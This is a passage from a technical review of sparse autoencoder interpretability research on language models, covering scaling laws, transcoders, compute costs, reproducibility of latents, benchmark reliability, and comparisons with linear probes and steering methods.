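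Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are designed to reduce this problem. They are trained to rebuild each activation as well as possible using only the first part of the dictionary, then using a larger part, and finally using the whole. The early latents have to cover broad properties because they must rebuild the activation without the narrow latents that come later.

Matryoshka SAEs show less absorption when more latents are active. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained small Matryoshka SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and scored them for absorption, with higher scores meaning less of it. The score was 90.8% with 20 active latents per token and 99.2% with 160. Randomly replacing some of the text with dots during training raised the score to 94.6% with 20 latents but slightly lowered it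 with 160. Researchers can therefore reduce absorption by using more active latents, but they then have more latents to read for each token.

Dead latents almost never activate, so they waste part of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one (4 million latents) and 65% in the largest (34 million). The largest dictionary therefore had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many that were not dead.

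Dead latents can largely be prevented. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction, and trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In their autoencoder with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without these measures.

### The scaling law and the error that remains

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error on GPT-4's activations depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$. Their fitted formula is

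$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

The error $L$ is a share of the variance in the activations, so 0.30 means the SAE misses 30% of it. The first term falls as the dictionary grows, while the second doesn't depend on its size.

| Latents in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
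| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited, if the formula holds | 0.20 | 0.18 |

With 32 active latents, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 71 times as many latents. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 128 achieves about 70% of the improvement that comes from making the smallest dictionary in the table 128 times larger, but it also leaves four times as many latents to interpret for each token.

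The remaining error surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough dictionary could in principle rebuild any activation. They suggest that part of each activation has little structure that a dictionary could capture. On random noise, the error fell far more slowly as the dictionary grew than it did on GPT-2's activations. Curved or multidimensional features could also contribute to the error. If so, it would include information the model uses, and adding latents would be an inefficient way to capture that information.

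Two other results suggest that the reconstruction error could be higher for frontier models in use. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. In GPT-2, activations at later tokens were also harder to reconstruct than those at earlier ones. All these SAEs were trained on passages of 64 tokens, far shorter than a reasoning model's chains of thought.

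Larger dictionaries did better on most other tests too. In GPT-2, they were more likely to contain a latent matching one of 61 known properties, such as the language of a text, and simple text patterns predicted their latents' activations more accurately. But many of the activations that Gao and colleagues sampled at random still had no single clear meaning, especially in GPT-4.

Part of the reason may be that an SAE has to rebuild everything in an activation, including punctuation and formatting. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,000 latents from a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only 17.2% represented a meaning or function that a fixed phrase or similar surface pattern couldn't explain. Training an SAE on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens raised the share to 34.8% without adding latents,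 but an average can't show which token a feature came from.

### Transcoders and circuit graphs

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a few active latents from a large dictionary.

This makes it possible to trace effects from one layer to the next. If researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of latent $i$ on a latent $j$ in a later layer is

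$$\text{effect}_{i \to j} = z_i \, (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the residual stream and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the direction that latent $j$ detects. If latent $i$ has a strength of 3 and the dot product is 0.4, it contributes 1.2 to the input of latent $j$. In a circuit graph, each node is a latent that is active on a given prompt, and each link is an effect of this kind. Researchers then remove everything that contributes little to the model's next token.

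An example from Claude 3 Sonnet, found with an ordinary SAE at one layer, suggests what the nodes can look like. Asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the model answered "Sacramento". The five latents whose removal most affected this answer represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California latent ranked only 97th by activation strength, so looking only at the most active latents would have missed it. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California latent had little effect. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

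With a separate transcoder for each layer, a feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten nodes in the graph. A cross-layer transcoder lets one latent contribute to the outputs of several layers, so one node may be enough. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders gave smaller graphs for the same share of the total effect. Many transcoders also included a direct linear path from input to output, which improved accuracy because the latents no longer had to represent the simplest part of the computation.

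Transcoders also make errors, and a graph leaves out whatever they miss. In the tests on Gemma 2 in *Gemma Scope* (2024), transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the same layers' outputs did, for an equal number of active latents. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one token and not another.

### The largest open releases

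Most researchers cannot afford to train SAEs on every layer of a large model, so they depend on SAEs that companies release. Google DeepMind (2024) trained its first Gemma Scope collection with about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

Gemma Scope 2 covers five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three points with up to about 262,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have residual-stream SAEs with a million latents. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion SAE and transcoder parameters for the project, which it called the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI company. Only the two smallest models have cross-layer transcoders that cover every layer.

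*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) added SAEs for every layer of seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. Its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 latents, with 50 or 100 active per token and almost none dead. These collections cover more layers than the 2024 experiments on Claude and GPT-4, but their dictionaries are much smaller and the models are well below the frontier. Google DeepMind may not go much further in this direction. Its interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

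### What covering a frontier model would cost

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close enough to the frontier for an estimate. Suppose that each of its 61 layers gets one SAE as large as GPT-4's, with 16.8 million latents and 40 billion training tokens. An SAE has about $2dn$ parameters, where $d$ is the width of the activations (7,168 here), and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token $T$:

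$$C = 61 \times 12\,d\,n\,T \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

This is about 36% of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro. Because so few latents are active, efficient code can skip most of the arithmetic. Gao and colleagues put the maximum reduction at sixfold, which would bring the figure down to about 6%. Reading all four strands of V4-Pro's widened residual stream could quadruple the compute required.

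The table shows how quickly training compute rises with dictionary size. It assumes the full sixfold reduction in compute and uses Gao and colleagues' finding that the number of tokens needed grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$. The errors are calculated from their GPT-4 formula with 32 active latents, so the last row is a long extrapolation.

| Latents per layer | Training tokens | Cost relative to V4-Pro's pretraining | Error |
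|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.6 billion | 0.06% | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 40 billion | 6% | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | 50 times | 0.25 |

These cost estimates are probably too low, because Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before their largest SAE stopped improving. A company could easily afford the first row and probably the second. The third would cost far more than the model and leave a quarter of the variance unexplained.

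Labelling and running the dictionaries would take compute beyond that used for training. The dictionaries in the second row would contain about a billion latents. If V4-Pro processed 10,000 tokens to label each one, labelling would take about 10²⁴ operations, or a tenth of its pretraining compute. Using the dictionaries would take even more compute. Running all 61 encoders on one token takes about 150 times as many operations as running V4-Pro on it, so continuous monitoring would require much smaller dictionaries or only a few layers.

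Whether SAEs need less compute relative to the model as models grow depends on how many latents each layer needs. Suppose a developer trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, which takes 100 times as much compute. If depth and width grow by the same factor, each increases about 2.2-fold. The next table shows how much the compute for the SAEs grows under three assumptions.

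| Latents per layer grow with | Growth in latents per layer | Growth in SAE cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's width | 2.2 times | 16 times |
| Parameters per layer | 4.6 times | 58 times |
| Total parameters | 10 times | 207 times |

To break even, the number of latents per layer must grow about 6.4 times for each tenfold increase in model size. *Qwen-Scope* uses the first rule for its ordinary models, with 16 latents for each dimension of width, which limits the compute needed but probably lets the error rise. In the quantization model of scaling, the number of skills grows in proportion to parameters. This supports the second rule if each skill belongs to one layer, and the third if every layer represents all the skills.

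Mixtures of experts make the third row more plausible. The compute needed to train them depends on the parameters they use for each token, but they could store features in all their parameters, and V4-Pro has 33 times as many parameters as it uses for each token. The Qwen team's 35-billion-parameter mixture of experts has activations no wider than those of its 2-billion-parameter model. The team also trained dictionaries four times as large for the mixture of experts, to capture finer detail.

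## Whether sparse autoencoders recover the units a model uses

A large dictionary with a low reconstruction error may still not contain the units the model uses. In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish four claims about SAEs that are easy to confuse. The table applies them to a hypothetical latent that activates on French text.

| Claim | What it means for this latent | A suitable test |
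|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The model has a French feature, and the latent points in its direction | Compare independent dictionaries, or use artificial data with known features |
| Clear meaning | The label "French" predicts when the latent is active | Try new French passages and near misses, such as Italian |
| Use by the model | The model relies on this direction when it chooses words | Edit the activation, with controls |
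| Usefulness | The latent helps someone do a task, such as filtering documents | Compare it with the best simpler method |

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. For example, a latent could detect French perfectly while the model used a different direction to decide which language to write in. The first three claims concern what an SAE reveals about the model, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

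### Different seeds, different latents

If SAEs recovered a model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one feed-forward layer. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired latents.

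A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents met this threshold, and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Such matches rarely arise by chance, since random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04. But the threshold is lenient, because two directions with a similarity of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart.

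Even with nine SAEs from separate training runs, about 35% of the latents in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents still had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions of its activity based on its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE also made a large difference.

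| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The SAE with the L1 penalty was the most reproducible but rebuilt the activations least accurately. Its reproducibility doesn't show that its latents are closer to the model's features, because the penalty could make every run merge the same properties.

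### Larger dictionaries and smaller units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, by moving latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If an added latent lowered the reconstruction error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but larger ones could still converge on the right features.

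Their second test is stronger evidence against that hope. They trained a meta-SAE, which reconstructs each decoder direction of another SAE from a few directions of its own. Using about four of its 2,304 directions at a time, it explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of 49,152 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

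Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to use few latents at a time can merge French and legal language into one latent. The same pressure towards sparsity explains why SAEs learn latents for combinations of features, and a larger dictionary has room for more of them. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE with one latent for each colour and each shape needs two active latents to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one, so training may produce a "blue square" latent instead of separate "blue" and "square" latents.

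The meta-SAE missed 45% of the variance. The parts it found in the Einstein latent would fit several German physicists, so the missing variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The latent isn't atomic, but it may still contain a feature that the smaller dictionary lacks.

### Scores that random networks can reach

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers of the same average and spread. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations of these randomised models. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which words in a passage would activate each latent. In the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and randomised networks. In a control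 where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores were close to chance.

One possible reason is that text itself has sparse structure, which even a random network preserves. Each word still produces its own activation, so an SAE can find a latent for it. Latents from the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, whereas those in later layers of the trained models responded to more varied tokens. A high description score is therefore evidence that a latent has a clear meaning, but not that the model learned anything. Stability was more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the descriptions could still score well.

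*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. Most of its tests used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one baseline, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The table compares this baseline's scores with those of ordinary SAEs.

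| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Near-random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These directions are less random than they sound. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by 0.02, far less than 0.6, so the SAE had plenty of room to learn. When the decoder directions stayed fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the fact-editing score to about 0.6. But if the starting points have nothing to do with the model's features, a near-random latent can hardly reach a similarity of 0.7 with any of them. The near-random SAE still scored nearly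 as well on most tests, which means the tests barely penalise directions that are far from correct.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, despite explaining about 67% of the variance. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common features. Interference between features is unusually high in this setting. The formula for random directions gives a typical noise of √(20/100), or 0.45, compared with 0.11 for 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that recovery was possible there, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery.

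### The atomic features theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the best case that SAEs recover something real. It starts from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the model's representation of a text is exactly a sum of the directions of atomic features, each multiplied by a non-negative strength. For any text, at most $K$ of the strengths are above zero. The directions must be distinct enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same vector.

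The second premise is that texts exist for every combination of $K$ features. Any smaller dictionary that describes all texts exactly must then use at least $2K$ latents for some of them. By analogy, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning could invent one word for both. To describe a tree standing alone, that person would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement", whereas a separate word for "tree" would be enough by itself.

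Real SAEs have too few latents for all the features and see only some texts, so the theory needs two more premises. In the training data, each feature must sometimes occur without any given other one, and the strengths must vary enough. (A second version of the theorem covers hierarchies, where "dog" never occurs without "animal".) The SAE must also use the right number of active latents and come close to the lowest possible error. A dictionary of $m$ latents then recovers feature $i$ whenever

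$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of texts that contain feature $i$, features are numbered from the most to the least common, and $C$ is a constant. In other words, the feature must be common compared with everything too rare to fit in the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, the right-hand side shrinks and rarer features pass the test.

The theorem's guarantee is weak. If feature frequencies fall with the square of the rank, a dictionary 256 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 16 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more than this minimum.

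Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector for search and comparison. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, again with a threshold of 0.7. More common features were more likely to have these matches. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of their directions matched. At most 15% matched for principal component analysis, a standard method that depends heavily on the data.

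The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. In the Gemini model, one latent in a dictionary of 512 was active on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the closest match was active on only 24% of words beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", and both groups had their own latents. With 131,072 latents, the broad latent was active on at least 93% of each group tested, alongside the narrower ones. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per text as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents had caused the splitting.

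These tests used embedding models, and their results may not apply to residual streams. An embedding model's output only has to make texts comparable, while a residual stream also carries information for attention and for predicting the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next. Agreement between dictionaries is also only indirect evidence that they recover the units a model uses, since they could all share a bias.

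### Common features, rare features and shared regions

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the theory guarantees recovery only for common features. In GPT-2, stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Removing stable latents also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower frequency.

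The number of recovered features can also grow while the share of matched latents falls. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents matched for Pythia, or about 14,000, and 30% for Llama, or about 39,000. The models differ, so this comparison only illustrates the possibility, but a larger dictionary could recover more features even if most of its additional latents were unreliable.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though, because Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched latents were active more often than those that every run shared. Gerasimov and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on their finding that unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of activation space that was largely the same from run to run. In an artificial test, they placed 20 of 100 known features in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but each latent for the 20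 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had located the plane but divided it differently. Something similar could happen with curved features, such as the ring of weekdays, which have no single correct set of directions.

The most direct challenge to the theory comes from changing the number of active latents. Peng and colleagues attribute compound latents to having too few active latents, so raising the number towards the right value should make dictionaries more consistent. In GPT-2, raising it from 32 to 80 made them less consistent. This could be because GPT-2 uses fewer than 32 features per token, but even 80 latents left 10% of the variance unexplained. A larger dictionary might explain some of that, but Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 includes an error term that no increase in dictionary size removes. Either these SAEs used the wrong number of active latents, or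 the theory's first premise, that internal activations are exact sparse sums, is false for language models.

The Einstein result allows a cleaner test. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied had only 35 to 44 latents active at a time, whatever their size. If the theory holds for GPT-2, dictionaries with more active latents should contain fewer compounds, and a meta-SAE should explain less of those dictionaries.

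For now, SAEs probably recover many common features, or at least the regions that contain them, but are unreliable for rare ones. This is a serious limit for safety work, because a trigger for hidden behaviour that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear only about 100 times in a billion tokens of training data.

### What an edit shows

To find out whether a model computes with a latent, researchers change it and watch the output. They can do so in two ways. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the original activation, $\mathbf{z}$ the latents' strengths, $D$ the matrix of their directions and $\mathbf{b}$ the decoder's offset. The SAE's error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z})$. To change the strengths to $\mathbf{z}'$, researchers can keep this error or discard it:

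$$\mathbf{h}'_{\text{keep}} = \mathbf{h} + D(\mathbf{z}' - \mathbf{z}), \qquad \mathbf{h}'_{\text{discard}} = \mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}'$$

The two results differ by exactly $\mathbf{e}$. Suppose the correct next word has a log-probability of −1.0 in the original model, −1.4 after reconstruction alone, and −1.6 after reconstruction without one latent. Comparing the last figure with the first would attribute a drop of 0.6 to removing the latent, but reconstruction alone causes 0.4 of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares reconstructions with and without the latent, which would give 0.2 here.

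*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the activation can predict much of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the error isn't just noise. Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 show that discarding the error can substantially degrade the model's performance, and this damage could easily exceed the effect of editing a single latent. Keeping the error avoids this damage, but the edited activation may still be one that the model would never produce on its own.

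Careful edits show that some latents affect the output. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the parameters of Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 to predict which tokens each latent promotes. They then removed latents whose predicted tokens formed a coherent set, on the prompts that activated those latents most. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this changed the score of the top predicted token more than removing a comparable latent did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparable latents. But only about a quarter of Gemma's latents passed the test for coherent tokens. The selection also partly guarantees the result, because they chose latents whose directions point towards those tokens.

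Hoang and colleagues removed the same latents from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that the effects rarely followed one consistent direction, so an effect measured in one context is a poor guide to the effect in another. Latents linked to facts, such as a city's country, had more orderly effects than those linked to operations such as copying a word from the prompt, which makes sense because the result of copying depends on the word. Observing when a latent is active doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it either. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that a latent more strongly associated with a task need not have a larger effect when researchers remove it.

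Even a successful edit can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe two perpendicular directions. Direction $\mathbf{d}$ differs between two prompts, but no later part of the model reads it. Direction $\mathbf{w}$ can change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it normally plays no role in distinguishing them. Now suppose a researcher copies the activation from prompt A to prompt B along the combined direction $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{w})/\sqrt{2}$. If the activation's strength along $\mathbf{d}$ is $s_A$ on prompt A and $s_B$ on prompt B, the edit adds

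$$\frac{s_A - s_B}{2}\,(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{w})$$

The part of the edit along $\mathbf{d}$ does nothing, while the part along $\mathbf{w}$ changes the answer through a route the model did not use to tell the prompts apart. If $s_A$ is 4 and $s_B$ is 0, the edit raises the component along $\mathbf{w}$ by 2, although neither prompt would have changed it.

Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where the model has to name the person who receives something. Editing one direction in a feed-forward layer cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the cases found in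 practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested the directions.

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz largely explained the excess. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If one part has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must have minus two times that effect. On a film-review task with a small Qwen model, a direction trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible had exactly this threefold effect. Changing only the training goal, to matching the effect of the whole, removed most of the excess in their experiments. Researchers can therefore copy the whole activation as a check and distrust any part that has a larger effect.

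These studies concern directions that researchers trained to change the output, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct activations. But picking, from thousands of latents, the ones that change the output most effectively could cause the same problem. The fact-editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used trains a mask to select latents, which may help explain why near-random directions do so well on it.

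A latent that the model uses can also look unused, because removing it may change nothing if the model has a backup route to the same answer. A convincing case that a model uses a latent therefore needs more than one edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls of equal size, replacement values that occur naturally, and tests of the later steps that the proposed explanation predicts.

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

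Researchers choose between types of SAE partly by their scores on SAEBench, a widely used set of tests. In May 2026, Chanin audited six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He repeated each test on one unchanged SAE, compared scores with the known truth on artificial data, and tracked scores as SAEs trained.

Two tests failed as measures of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing latents tied to one category leaves similar categories alone. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, but a difference between two single runs had to reach 0.083 to be reliable. With 500 removed, scores fell as training went on, as if training made the SAE worse. Scores on Spurious Correlation Removal, which tests whether deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, also fell, and in some settings they were higher for SAEs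 that matched the true features less well.

The remaining tests can separate very different SAEs but often fail to separate close variants. Across four versions of one design, each trained three times, only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Much of the published progress in SAE design consists of similarly small improvements, so some of it may be noise.

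A test can give repeatable scores and still fail to distinguish ordinary SAEs from near-random directions. For the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin estimates that two single scores on the fact-editing test differ reliably if the gap is more than 0.004. The test is one of the most precise in the set, yet near-random directions scored as well on it as ordinary SAEs. On the test of detecting a concept from one latent, the threshold is 0.035, so the 0.03 gap between ordinary and near-random SAEs could be noise. The 0.03 gap in description accuracy exceeds that test's threshold of 0.016 and is probably real, but small.

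The most reliable test in the audit, a version of concept detection called sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of five. More data can reduce noise, but it can't ensure that higher scores reflect better recovery. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues suggest testing their partly random SAEs alongside every new design and crediting the new design only if it scores substantially higher.

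## Where sparse features help in practice and where simpler methods do better

SAEs could be useful even if their latents only partly match the features a model uses. Simpler methods have usually beaten them when people want to detect or change a known property and have labelled examples of it, such as harmful and harmless requests. SAEs have a better record at finding things nobody thought to label, such as an objective a model learned in training, but few studies of this use compare them with strong alternatives.

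### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses every dimension of an activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might avoid this.

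Researchers trained linear probes on model activations and probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents to detect harmful prompts. They used 4,046 training prompts and activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. The linear probe's AUC on the test set was 0.999. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the test set. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

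Some of the missing information was in the SAE's reconstruction error. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUC hardly changed on familiar kinds of prompt but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, up from at most one in a thousand.

### Sparse probing on 113 datasets

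In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on Gemma-2-9B, using 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They did this once with five standard types of classifier, including the usual linear probe, and once with SAE probes added.

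With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it among the methods to choose from slightly lowered the average test score. Including it made no meaningful difference when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than linear probes when some training labels were wrong.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

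On a page about detecting personal information for the company Rakuten, Goodfire objects that recent evaluations have mostly used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, which may undervalue SAEs in real use. The objection applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted labels and also used test data that differed from the training data, though on only eight datasets.

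Their study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAE probes look good. SAE probes that read only a text's last token beat the other methods on 2.2% of datasets. When they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6%, but the linear probe was still reading only the last token. Once the linear probe could also combine information from all tokens, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels had presented probing as a promising use for SAEs in an earlier post, but later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative".

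### AxBench and the choice of latent

Steering changes a model's answer by changing its activations while it writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

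| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

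Difference in means is the average activation on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't. Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activations.

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues chose latents using the same labelled examples that the other methods had. Most of the shortfall therefore came from poorly labelled latents, not missing ones. But counting words did almost as well, so the task was easy. Better detection also didn't improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors, yet it steered worse than the SAE.

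Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents chosen by their effect on the output steered much better than latents whose activity merely matched the concept, and they recommend choosing latents this way. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used both criteria. They matched latents in the 9-billion-parameter model to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches that also affected the output. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

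Part of the improvement came from easier concepts, since prompting also scored higher on these tags. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a good latent, whereas a user with a particular concept in mind may find none. Their result shows that AxBench underestimated the best SAE latents, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best general choice for steering.

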